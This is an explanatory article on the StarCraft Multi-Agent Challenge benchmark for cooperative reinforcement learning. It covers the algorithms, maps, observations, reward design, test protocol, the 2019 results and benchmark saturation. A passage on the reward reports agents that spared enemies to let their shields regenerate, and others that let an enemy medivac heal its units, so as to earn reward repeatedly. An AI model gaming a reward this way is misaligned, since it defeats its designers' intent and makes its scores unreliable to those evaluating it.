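# The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and its saturation as a benchmark for cooperative reinforcement learning

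## Cooperative learning, decentralised control and the algorithms compared

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a benchmark for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error to act as a team. It consists of short battles, called maps, in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in scripted opponent controls the other. The score is the win rate, the share of test games in which the learning team destroys all enemy units before a time limit. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) introduced SMAC in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* because most papers in the field tested their algorithms on one-off toy problems, which made progress hard to measure. By 2021 several algorithms won nearly every game on most maps, and researchers have since asked what those scores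 measure.

### Policies, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes something, acts, and receives a number called the reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a problem that is about the smallest with all the parts needed here. Two rescuers are looking for a victim, who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that indicates the correct door 80% of the time. They cannot talk, and each must enter one door. The team's reward is 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, and −2 if they split up.

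A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. Each rescuer has four policies: always go left, always go right, follow the signal, or do the opposite of the signal. The value of a pair of policies is its average reward. If both rescuers follow their signals, both are right with probability 0.64, both are wrong with probability 0.04, and they choose different doors with probability 0.32, so the value is 6.4 − 0.4 − 0.64 = 5.36. None of the sixteen pairs has a higher value. A planner who saw both signals and sent both rescuers through the same door would average 6.0, so keeping the signals private lowers the team's average reward by 0.64.

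If the penalty for splitting up is 20 instead of 2 and the signals are just as accurate, following them yields −0.4 on average. Under the best pair of policies, both rescuers then ignore the signals and always enter the same fixed door, which yields 0 on average.

The rescuers act once, whereas a battle runs over many steps. There the agents try to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

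$$R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Samvelyan and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size. A value is an expected return. The most important one below is the action value, written $Q$, which is the return expected after taking a given action now and acting well from then on. An agent with accurate action values needs no other policy, since it can take the action with the highest value, known as the greedy choice.

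### The Dec-POMDP

The standard formal model of such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* defines it as a list of eight elements, $\langle S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, \gamma \rangle$.

| Element | Meaning | Two rescuers | A SMAC map |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | number of agents | 2 | number of allied units |
| $S$ | possible states of the world | victim left or right | positions, health and so on of all units |
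| $U$ | actions open to each agent | enter left, enter right | move, stop, attack a given enemy |
| $P$ | probability of each next state, given the state and everyone's actions | not needed, as there is one step | the game engine |
| $r$ | the one reward that all agents share | 10, −10 or −2 | damage dealt, kills and victory |
| $Z$ | possible observations | signal left, signal right | features of nearby units and terrain |
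| $O$ | how the state gives rise to each agent's observation | correct with probability 0.8 | only what lies within sight range |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor | not needed | 0.99 |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. The agents do not see the state. Agent $a$ has only its history $\tau^a$, the record of its own observations and actions, and its policy maps that history to an action. The usual way to handle a history is with a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, warns that a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory, though it may do well when the problem is not really partially observable.

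Finding the best joint policy is much harder than finding the best policy for one agent. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents, for tasks with fewer steps than states. This places it among the hardest problems in NEXP, the class for which a computer can check a guessed answer in exponential time. So no algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. A single agent needs only polynomial time if it sees the state, while exact algorithms for one with partial observations need exponential time in the worst case.

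By Amato's rough count, an agent with $|U|$ actions, $|Z|$ observations and $H$ steps has $|U|^{|Z|^H}$ policies. With two actions and two observations, that is 4 policies for one step, as with the rescuers, and about 4.3 billion for five steps. Two such agents with five steps have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of policies. But the number of policies cannot be the whole explanation, because a central controller that saw every observation would have even more.

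The central controller's history, however, contains everything any agent has observed about the state, so the controller can replace it with a belief, which gives a probability for each possible state. Garrido-Merchán explains that this fails with two agents because each must predict the other's actions without seeing the observations they depend on. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) write in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that the agents have "no common signal they can condition their actions on".

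Bernstein and colleagues prove hardness by turning a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to cover a huge grid with tiles when only certain tiles may lie side by side. In the task, each agent learns one position on the grid and names a tile for it. The team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one valid covering. Because neither agent knows the other's position, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if their policies together encode a valid covering of the entire grid.

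These worst-case results don't show how hard any particular SMAC map is, or whether agents on the maps lack any information they need. Researchers later tested the second question with agents that observe only the current timestep.

### Centralised training with decentralised execution

In practice, researchers train neural networks instead of seeking provably optimal policies, mostly using centralised training with decentralised execution. StarCraft battles run in simulation, so the learning algorithm can use the full game state and every agent's history during training. At test time, each agent can use only its own history. The idea came from planning, where, according to Oliehoek and colleagues, a central computation produces the plans offline and the agents only carry them out.

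The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls centralised training with decentralised execution the dominant approach to cooperative learning, and describes it as a design principle rather than a single algorithm. Amato knows of no formal definition, and counts training as centralised if it uses any information or coordination that the agents lack at execution. One family of methods, which includes the centralised form of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), uses a central value estimate to adjust the policies directly. IQL, VDN and QMIX learn action values instead.

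### Independent Q-learning

Independent Q-learning (IQL) treats the team as a collection of single learners. Each agent $a$ keeps its own estimate $Q_a$ and after each step moves it some way towards a target:

$$Q_a(\tau^a, u^a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q_a(\tau^a, u^a) + \eta\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q_a(\tau'^a, u')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the team's reward, $\tau'^a$ is the agent's history one step later, and $\eta$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket adds the reward just received to the agent's current estimate of what will follow. When a neural network replaces the table, training reduces the squared difference between $Q_a$ and the bracket. To explore, each agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and the greedy one otherwise. In the 2019 SMAC experiments, $\varepsilon$ fell from 1.0 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps. All agents in those experiments shared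 one set of network weights, so training was partly centralised even for the "independent" learners.

IQL lacks the convergence guarantees of single-agent Q-learning because each agent's environment includes its teammates, which keep changing as they learn (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). The shared reward can also mislead. A rescuer that picks the correct door while its partner tries the wrong one receives −2 and lowers its value estimate for a good choice. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call such signals spurious rewards in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Even so, Rashid and colleagues describe IQL as a surprisingly strong baseline in practice.

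The opposite extreme is to train the whole team as a single agent. On the map 5m_vs_6m, where 5 marines face 6, a living marine has up to eleven actions: moving in four directions, stopping, and attacking any of six targets. The team therefore has up to $11^5 = 161{,}051$ joint actions, and the number grows exponentially with team size. Sunehag and colleagues found another problem with only two players: their centralised learners settled on inefficient policies in which one agent did the work and the other was "lazy", because the second agent's exploration hindered the first and lowered the team's reward.

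### VDN: the team's value as a sum

Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues proposed, give the team one value and build it by adding up one value per agent:

$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u}) = \sum_{a=1}^{n} Q_a(\tau^a, u^a)$$

The bold letters stand for the histories and actions of all agents together. Each agent's network takes that agent's observation as input and outputs a value for every action. During training, the agents play with some random actions mixed in, and the program stores the games. It then samples stored games, adds up the values of the actions that the agents took, and compares this sum with the target $r + \gamma \sum_a \max_{u'} Q_a(\tau'^a, u')$. The squared difference is the error, and its gradient flows back through the sum into every agent's network. No agent has a reward of its own, so only the sum estimates a return, and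 a single $Q_a$ need not.

The agents do not need the sum at test time. Each term depends on the action of one agent, so the sum is largest when each agent maximises its own term. On 5m_vs_6m, the five marines compare eleven values each, 55 in all, and choose the same joint action as a central controller comparing all 161,051 joint actions.

### QMIX: a mixing network with non-negative weights

QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, replaces the sum with a learned function of the agents' values:

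$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u}, s) = f_s\big(Q_1(\tau^1,u^1), \dots, Q_n(\tau^n,u^n)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } a$$

The inequality is the monotonicity constraint, meaning that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. A small neural network, the mixing network, computes $f_s$ and satisfies the constraint because its weights are never negative. Separate networks called hypernetworks generate those weights from the full game state $s$, taking absolute values as the last step. The team's value can therefore depend on the state in any way while staying monotonic in the agents' values. Training reduces the same kind of error as in VDN, with $f_s$ in place of the sum. After training, the mixing network and hypernetworks, which are the only parts that use the full state, are no longer needed.

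Each agent's own best action still gives the best joint action. If agent 1 switches from its part of any joint action to the action with the highest $Q_1$, then $Q_1$ rises or stays the same and the other agents' values do not change, so by the constraint $Q_{tot}$ cannot fall. Repeating this for the other agents leaves every agent taking its own best action, with $Q_{tot}$ at least as high as at the start. Since this works from any starting point, no joint action has a higher $Q_{tot}$. VDN's sum is the special case in which every derivative equals 1. The result concerns only the estimated team value, so the team can still play badly if the estimate is poor.

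Rashid and colleagues built a two-step game to show how QMIX's greater flexibility can help. In the first step, Agent 1 chooses which of two games both agents play in the second. One gives a reward of 7 whatever the agents do. The other gives 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if only one of them does, and 0 if neither does. A sum of one value per agent cannot fit this second set of rewards, because the values of (A, A) and (B, B) would have to add up to the same total as those of (A, B) and (B, A), and here the totals are 8 and 2. VDN estimated the best outcome at 6.51, so its agents chose the safe game and received 7. QMIX learned the correct value of 8, and its agents received that reward. However, monotonic mixing cannot accurately represent situations where one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment.

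### Saturation

These algorithms can be ranked by win rate only while their win rates differ. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. For example, five algorithms might all be stuck at a 60% win rate on a hard map, and a better algorithm could make that map useful for ranking again.

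They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get $R$, and define their saturation index as $\exp(-R^2)$, which equals 1 when the top five tie. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation. Their definition of saturation applies fairly easily to SMAC, but the index applies less well because its standard error reflects the limited number of test items, while a learning algorithm's win rate also varies between training runs.

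Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, had earlier distinguished saturation from plateaus that occur because methods stop improving or researchers lose interest. They thought that continuing to use a saturated benchmark was perhaps worse than abandoning it, because differences between systems become harder to establish and the remaining gains come increasingly from tuning to the benchmark's peculiarities.

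Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself, because if a benchmark is valid, meaning that it tests the ability it is supposed to test, scores at the ceiling mean that the task is solved. In SMAC, the win rate directly measures whether the agents beat the scripted opponent, but no win rate can show whether beating it requires coordination based on private observations. In the example of the two rescuers with the penalty of 20, the best possible team enters the same door every time, so it reaches the highest achievable score without either rescuer using a signal.

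## What a SMAC battle consists of

Researchers who study single agents have long compared their algorithms on shared tasks, such as the Atari games in the Arcade Learning Environment. Samvelyan and colleagues wanted shared tasks for cooperative teams, because they found some of the existing one-off problems too simple and others tuned to the algorithm being tested. They based theirs on StarCraft II, a Blizzard strategy game that already had a programming interface for research.

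In a full game of StarCraft II, a player gathers resources, constructs buildings, raises an army and fights with it. Players call the economic and strategic side macromanagement, and the control of individual units in a fight micromanagement. SMAC keeps only the fights. Micromanagement takes a lot of skill on its own, and amateur and professional players practise it separately. By 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar was playing the full game at an impressive level, but a single central controller gave orders to every unit, so it had no teammates to coordinate with. SMAC therefore gives each unit its own agent with a restricted view, which turns a fight into a Dec-POMDP. SMAC was not meant as training for the full game, and its designers changed several of the game's rules to make the task more decentralised.

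### The fourteen maps

Each map fixes the two armies, their starting positions, the terrain, and a time limit in steps, after which an undecided game counts as a defeat. The map names mostly describe the armies. On 3s5z, for example, both sides have three stalkers and five zealots. The table lists the 14 maps of the 2019 paper, and its last column gives the size of each agent's action set. The time limits come from d4marl's *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)*, a software guide to the benchmark.

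| Group | Map | Learning team | Enemy | Time limit (steps) | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 2s3z | 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | the same | 120 | 11 |
| | 3s5z | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | the same | 150 | 14 |
| | 1c3s5z | 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | the same | 180 | 15 |
| Asymmetric | 5m_vs_6m | 5 marines | 6 marines | 70 | 12 |
| | 10m_vs_11m | 10 marines | 11 marines | 150 | 17 |
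| | 27m_vs_30m | 27 marines | 30 marines | 180 | 36 |
| | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 3 stalkers, 6 zealots | 170 | 15 |
| | MMM2 | 1 medivac, 2 marauders, 7 marines | 1 medivac, 3 marauders, 8 marines | 180 | 18 |
| Micro-trick | 2s_vs_1sc | 2 stalkers | 1 spine crawler | 300 | 7 |
| | 3s_vs_5z | 3 stalkers | 5 zealots | 250 | 11 |
| | 6h_vs_8z | 6 hydralisks | 8 zealots | 150 | 14 |
| | bane_vs_bane | 20 zerglings, 4 banelings | the same | 200 | 30 |
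| | 2c_vs_64zg | 2 colossi | 64 zerglings | 400 | 70 |
| | corridor | 6 zealots | 24 zerglings | 400 | 30 |

On the symmetric maps the armies are equal, and the agents have to learn which units are strong against which. On the asymmetric maps the enemy has one or more extra units, so to win, the team has to choose its targets by their remaining health. Each micro-trick map requires a particular manoeuvre, and Blizzard's *StarCraft Master* challenge missions inspired some of these maps. The armies on bane_vs_bane are also equal, but it is a micro-trick map because the outcome depends on where the units stand when the banelings explode. Samvelyan and colleagues also sorted the maps into easy, hard and super hard by how well the first algorithms did on them.

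The code repository holds 23 maps. Most of the nine that the paper leaves out are smaller or more even versions of those in the table, such as 3m and 8m (equal teams of marines), 8m_vs_9m, and 3s_vs_3z. A quite different one is so_many_baneling, where seven zealots must spread out to minimize the damage from 32 exploding banelings. Samvelyan and colleagues revised their selection once between versions of the paper, and later researchers have chosen their own maps, so two averages "over SMAC" may cover different maps.

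### The units

StarCraft II has three races, the Terrans, the Protoss and the Zerg, and all units on one side belong to the same race. The unit descriptions below come mostly from *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), which had to define what each unit does in order to rebuild the benchmark without the commercial game. The judgement on the colossus comes from *SMACv2*, which introduced a later version of the benchmark.

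| Unit | Race | What matters in the fight |
|---|---|---|
| Marine (m) | Terran | shoots quickly from a distance, dies easily |
| Marauder | Terran | sturdier than a marine and hits harder, cannot hit flying units |
| Medivac | Terran | flies and heals teammates, cannot attack |
| Stalker (s) | Protoss | strong at a distance, fragile |
| Zealot (z) | Protoss | fights at close quarters, does less damage, survives many hits |
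| Colossus (c) | Protoss | very powerful, hits several units at once, can cross obstacles |
| Zergling (zg) | Zerg | very fast and very fragile, dangerous in numbers |
| Baneling | Zerg | explodes among its enemies and dies, can kill several zerglings |
| Hydralisk (h) | Zerg | shoots from a distance |
| Spine crawler (sc) | Zerg | very strong, cannot move |

Every unit has hit points, the amount of damage it can take before it dies. Protoss units also have a shield, which an attacker must deplete before the unit loses hit points. The shield grows back after the unit has gone some time without taking damage, which later caused a problem with the reward.

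### Focus fire, kiting and walls

Focus fire means several units attack one enemy until it dies, then turn to the next. It works because a marine with one hit point left deals as much damage as a healthy one, so only kills reduce the enemy's firepower. Focus fire can also waste damage through overkill, when units deal more damage to a target than is needed to kill it.

Some arithmetic on 5m_vs_6m shows the size of both effects. A marine has 45 hit points and each shot removes 6, so it dies at the eighth shot. For simplicity, this count assumes that all marines fire in volleys at the same rate and that the team loses none of its own. If the five marines each shoot at a different enemy and then all shoot at the sixth, the enemies fire 50 shots before the last one dies. If all five always shoot at the same enemy, each target takes two volleys, or ten shots where eight would do, and the enemies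 fire 42. If the marines also never fire more shots at a target than they need to kill it, the number falls to 36. The enemies need at least 40 hits to kill all five marines, so differences of this size can decide the game. In a real battle the team loses marines as it fights, so killing the enemies takes longer.

Avoiding overkill is a coordination problem because all agents choose their actions at the same moment. A marine can only avoid a wasted shot if it can predict where its teammates will aim. It can do this without communicating if the agents have learned a shared convention, such as who attacks the nearest enemy and who attacks the second nearest.

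Kiting means making the enemy chase you while staying out of its reach. On 3s_vs_5z, a stalker shoots at a zealot, walks away while its weapon recharges, then turns and shoots again. Zealots beat stalkers at close range, and Samvelyan and colleagues call kiting the only winning strategy on this map. The stalkers must keep this up for at least 100 steps, so the reward for a good early decision can come much later.

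On the corridor map, six zealots face 24 zerglings, which would surround and overwhelm them in the open. If the zealots stand side by side across the map's narrow passage, or choke point, the zerglings can reach them only from the front, and most have to wait behind the others. Each zealot has to hold its position, because one out of place leaves a gap in the line.

Michalski and colleagues watched agents that they had trained in SMAClite and saw several such tactics:

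- On 2s_vs_1sc, one stalker drew the spine crawler's attacks until it had little health left, then backed away so that the crawler turned to the other stalker.
- On bane_vs_bane, the team's zerglings ran away from the enemy banelings while its own banelings charged and exploded among the enemy.
- On 3s5z, the whole team attacked the enemy stalkers first, and badly wounded units stepped back to let healthy ones take the hits.

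The zealots on corridor also formed a line, but this is weaker evidence about the original map. When Michalski and colleagues moved the same agents to SMAC without further training, the agents' average return on corridor fell from 20.25 to 4.48. The researchers suspect that zerglings in StarCraft II are much better at surrounding a line of zealots than the ones they had programmed.

### What an agent sees and does in one step

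At each environment step, every living agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The game then runs for eight ticks of its internal clock, and the team receives the reward it earned during those ticks. At the game's normal speed, a tick is a sixteenth of a second, so a step lasts half a second. A battle can last at most 35 seconds of game time on 5m_vs_6m and 200 seconds on corridor.

An agent observes only what lies within nine grid squares of it. The maps are 32 by 32 squares, so it can see at most a quarter of the area. For each unit in range, the agent receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type. Units in StarCraft itself have different sight ranges, but SMAC uses nine for all of them. SMACv2 later changed the ranges and randomised the starting positions.

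The lists are short on 5m_vs_6m because no unit has a shield and all units are the same type. Michalski and colleagues describe them as follows.

| | One marine's observation | Global state |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | 4 numbers: which directions are free | none |
| Enemies | 6 × 5: in range or not, distance, x, y, health | 6 × 3: health, x, y |
| Teammates | 4 × 5: visible or not, distance, x, y, health | included in the next row |
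| Own unit, or whole team | 1: own health | 5 × 4: health, weapon cooldown, x, y |
| Last actions | none | 5 × 12 |
| Total | 55 | 98 |

If a unit is dead or out of sight, all its entries in the observation are zero, so an agent can't tell a dead teammate from a distant one. Observations can also include the last actions of visible teammates and the height and walkability of the surrounding ground, but Samvelyan and colleagues left both out of their experiments. They did add each agent's identity number, so two marines in the same situation can act differently even though they share network weights.

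The global state covers the whole map and is used only for training. It also contains the cooldown, the time before a unit can attack again, which agents do not observe even for their own unit. To kite well on 3s_vs_5z, an agent therefore has to remember when it last fired.

The restricted view hides more at the start of a battle than during the fighting. In SMAClite's example of a map like 10m_vs_11m, the centres of the two armies start 14 squares apart, too far for any unit to see the enemy. The armies then march towards each other, and once they are fighting directly, most units can see all the enemies.

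The guide to DI-engine, a software library for reinforcement learning, lists the actions by number. Action 0 does nothing, 1 stops the unit, 2 to 5 move it north, south, east or west, and each number from 6 upwards attacks one particular enemy. A unit therefore has six basic actions plus one per enemy, for a total that ranges from 7 on 2s_vs_1sc to 70 on 2c_vs_64zg. Action 0 is the only one available to dead units and is unavailable to living ones, so a living marine on 5m_vs_6m chooses among at most eleven of its twelve actions. A medivac has actions for healing particular teammates instead of attacking enemies.

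At every step the environment gives the learning program a list of available actions, and it stops with an error if an agent chooses any other. An attack is available only if the target is within a distance of six. Samvelyan and colleagues introduced this limit because StarCraft II automatically finds a path and moves the unit into range when a player orders an attack on a distant target. Agents have a sight range of nine, so they see most enemies before they can attack them and must first decide where to move. The game still handles some movement within the limit. A zealot has to stand next to its target to hit it, but if ordered to attack an enemy five squares away, it walks there by itself.

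### The enemy and the missing return fire

Samvelyan and colleagues write that the game's built-in AI controls the enemy at level 7, "very difficult", and that their experiments suggest this setting "does significantly impact" how the enemy handles its units. Michalski and colleagues doubted this because the enemies they watched behaved so simply. They ran random agents on MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor with a fixed random seed and varied the difficulty level. The enemies behaved identically at every level, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. Removing the AI player from the game didn't change the results either.

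This is convincing evidence, at least for the three maps. The 2019 sentence may be missing a "not", since it opens by contrasting its finding with the level just named. According to Michalski and colleagues, a script in the map file gives the enemy units a single order at the start, which is to attack-move to a certain point, usually where the learning team starts. A unit under this order marches to the point and attacks whatever it meets on the way. The game's standard rules for units without further instructions determine which target it picks. In SMAClite's version of these rules, it takes the closest target and generally keeps it until the target dies or gets out of range. SMAC's designers set up the map files so that units target healers first, and a medivac that strays to the front therefore soon dies.

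The enemies therefore never retreat, never kite and have no plan that they could change. They do react to where the agents stand, which is why the bait on 2s_vs_1sc works. But they start from the same place in every game and set off towards the same point.

In ordinary StarCraft II, an idle unit automatically shoots back when attacked and attacks enemies that come near. If the learning team's units did this, a team whose agents chose "stop" at every step would still fight, and the automatic behavior would account for part of every win rate. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore gave the learning team copies of the units with two settings changed, so that they neither look for targets nor respond to attacks. The enemy units keep the automatic behavior, so an untrained team mostly stands or wanders about while the enemy shoots it.

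### The reward, worked out on 5m_vs_6m

A team that acts at random almost never wins such a fight, so a reward for victory alone would give it hardly anything to learn from. SMAC offers this sparse reward as an option, +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat. The default is a shaped reward, which also pays for partial progress. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it as a sum of three terms. With the scaling that Michalski and colleagues describe, the reward for one step is

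$$r = \frac{20}{R_{\max}}\left(D + 10\,K + 200\,W\right), \qquad R_{\max} = \sum_{e}\left(H_e + 10\right) + 200$$

Here $D$ is the hit points and shield points that the enemies lost in this step, $K$ is the number of enemies that died, and $W$ is 1 if the team has just won and 0 otherwise. $H_e$ is the full health and shield of enemy $e$. Dividing by $R_{\max}$ and multiplying by 20 makes the rewards of a perfect game add up to 20 on every map, regardless of army size.

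On 5m_vs_6m the six enemy marines have 6 × 45 = 270 hit points, and the team earns one point for each hit point it removes. Killing all six marines earns another 60 points and winning earns 200, so $R_{\max}$ is 530. Rewards are then multiplied by 20/530, so a shot that removes 6 hit points earns 6 × 20/530, or about 0.23. Each marine killed is worth 55 points, 45 for damage and 10 for the kill, or about 2.08 after scaling.

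A team that kills five of the six enemies and then loses earns 275 points, a return of about 10.4 without discounting. If it also shoots the last enemy down to 3 hit points, the return is almost 12. The win rate is zero in both cases, so a rising return during training can mean that the agents are still losing, but by less. This is one reason why SMAC ranks algorithms by win rate. The reward still strongly favours winning, because the last kill also earns the victory bonus, which makes that step worth at least 210 points, about 40% of the total.

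The default reward ignores the team's own losses, so a win with one surviving marine earns as much as a win with five. Michalski and colleagues noticed that stalkers on 3s_vs_5z became careless about kiting when only a few zealots remained, and attributed this to the lack of a penalty for dying. *UneVEn* (2020) uses another version of the benchmark, in which the team also loses reward when its own units take damage or die. This penalty usually has a weight of 0.5, and a weight of 1 makes both sides' losses count equally. Returns under the two rewards are not comparable, though win rates are computed in the same way.

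Shields and healing can let agents earn reward without winning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects first-hand accounts of learning programs that surprised their makers, including one from Mikayel Samvelyan. In his account, agents fighting Protoss units learned to spare enemies they could have killed, wait for their shields to regenerate, and shoot the shields down again, earning reward for the same damage repeatedly. The designers later patched this.

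Michalski and colleagues describe SMAC's code as doing the opposite. They say it subtracts each enemy's new health from its old health, so the agents lose reward whenever an enemy medivac heals someone. Under that rule, agents gain nothing by sparing an enemy, because they only regain the reward they lost when it healed. The two accounts contradict each other and probably describe the code before and after a change. A form of the exploit reappeared in SMAClite, which does not deduct healing. Agents on MMM2 left the enemy medivac until last and at times stopped shooting so that it could heal other enemy units. Their average return was 24.63, above the nominal maximum of 20.

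This makes returns on the Protoss maps and on MMM2 hard to interpret without knowing which version of the code produced them. It doesn't affect the sums for 5m_vs_6m, where the units have no shields and no healer.

### The prescribed test

Samvelyan and colleagues set a common test procedure so that results from different laboratories could be compared. Training pauses after every 10,000 environment steps, and the team plays 32 test games. In these games the agents always take the greedy action instead of exploring. Each game accounts for about three percentage points of the win rate, so one test gives only a rough estimate.

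Samvelyan and colleagues repeat the whole training five times from different random seeds and report the median of the five win rates, plotted with the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. They prefer the median to the mean because outliers don't affect it. With five runs, the median is the middle win rate, so it can stay near 100% even if two of the five teams never learn to win. For the final result on each map, they take the highest median from any test in the last 250,000 steps of training, which slightly favours lucky tests.

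Five runs per map was a compromise to limit computing time. One run took 8 to 16 hours on a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card of the time. Testing one algorithm on all 14 maps took 70 runs, or 560 to 1,120 hours on a single card.

The rules forbid any change to the test environment, including the observations, state, actions, game mechanics, number of ticks per step, map files, difficulty setting and time limits. Centralised training is allowed, but execution in the test games must be decentralised. Samvelyan and colleagues "encourage" everyone to use the default reward on all maps. They state how many steps they trained for and recommend that others do likewise, but they set no upper limit, so later researchers can train for longer and still follow the rules.

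The game itself can also change, because Blizzard released new versions of StarCraft II. In the notes to WhiRL's *SMAC*, the benchmark's public code, the developers warn that results are not always comparable between versions, and that version 4.6.2, used in the 2019 paper, differs from 4.10. Two papers can therefore report different win rates for the same algorithm on identical map files partly because their experiments used different versions of the game.

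## The first results in 2019

Samvelyan and colleagues presented SMAC at a conference in Montreal in May 2019. Their short abstract described 22 maps and referred readers to a longer paper for the results. The early version of that paper compared IQL, QMIX and COMA, using 12 runs of 10 million environment steps each. For the December 2019 version, Samvelyan and colleagues cut the set to 14 maps and the number of runs to five, added VDN, and updated the networks after every game instead of every eighth game. Six of the researchers reprinted the December results in the long QMIX paper of 2020 and analysed them further. Most of the follow-up tests below come from that paper.

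COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, adjusts the agents' policies directly and uses a central value estimate to compare each agent's action with the alternatives. The fifth method involved no learning and used a hand-written focus-fire rule, in which the whole team attacks the closest enemy until it dies, then the next closest.

### Win rates on 14 maps

The table gives win rates in percent. Each figure is the best median from late in training for the four learning algorithms, and the mean over 1,000 games for the rule. The bottom row averages the figures above it, with every map counting equally.

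| Class | Map | QMIX | VDN | IQL | COMA | Focus-fire rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2s_vs_1sc | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| | 2s3z | 99 | 97 | 75 | 43 | 90 |
| | 3s5z | 97 | 84 | 10 | 1 | 42 |
| | 1c3s5z | 97 | 91 | 21 | 31 | 81 |
| | 10m_vs_11m | 97 | 97 | 34 | 7 | 12 |
| Hard | 2c_vs_64zg | 58 | 21 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| | bane_vs_bane | 85 | 94 | 99 | 64 | 43 |
| | 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 70 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
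| | 3s_vs_5z | 87 | 91 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Super Hard | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 27m_vs_30m | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | MMM2 | 69 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | corridor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | **Average** | **65** | **53** | **31** | **18** | **19** |

QMIX leads VDN by about 12 points on average, but nearly all of that lead comes from three maps: MMM2, 27m_vs_30m and 2c_vs_64zg. On the other eleven maps, the two algorithms differ by about one point on average, and VDN is ahead on bane_vs_bane and 3s_vs_5z.

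The oddest result is on bane_vs_bane, where IQL, which learns no centralised value, beat both VDN and QMIX. Rashid and colleagues observe that IQL easily found a winning strategy while the other methods struggled and varied widely between runs, but they don't explain why.

The developers at WhiRL now call the data from these runs outdated because StarCraft II has changed. The table still shows how the algorithms compared with each other in 2019, but it is a poor baseline for algorithms trained on newer versions of the game.

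### How much the focus-fire rule shows

The rule averaged 19%, just above COMA. It also beat IQL on the three symmetric maps, 2s3z, 3s5z and 1c3s5z, by 60 points on the last. It had an advantage over the learning teams because it was not bound by the limits on what each unit can see and always had the location of the closest enemy.

The rule's win rate was zero on nine of the 14 maps. Rashid and colleagues conclude that SMAC "requires more complex behaviour than naively focus-firing the closest enemy". The experiment supports this but little more, because the rule can fail on a map that is very easy to learn. On 2s_vs_1sc, one of the nine, every learning algorithm won at least 98% of its games. According to the early version of the SMAC paper, the strategy for that map is "alternating fire", which a rule that only picks targets cannot produce.

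The failure on 5m_vs_6m may be mainly due to overkill, which can decide the game according to the simplified count given earlier. A rule that also avoided wasted shots might have won a fair number of games, but the experiment did not include one.

The rule had more information than any agent, so it lost on those nine maps because its tactics were worse. The result therefore does not show that the agents need each other's private observations either.

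### Easy, Hard and Super Hard

Rashid and colleagues write that they used the results in the same table to group the maps into three difficulty classes, based on the overall performance of all the algorithms. QMIX exceeded a 95% win rate on all five Easy maps, which they recommend keeping as sanity checks for new code. The five Super Hard maps are those where every algorithm did poorly, although QMIX alone made real progress on two of them.

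The classes therefore reflect what these algorithms could do in 2019, with these settings and this amount of training, rather than any property of the maps themselves, such as the size of the enemy's advantage. If IQL had been the only algorithm tested, bane_vs_bane would have been one of the two easiest maps and 3s5z one of the harder ones.

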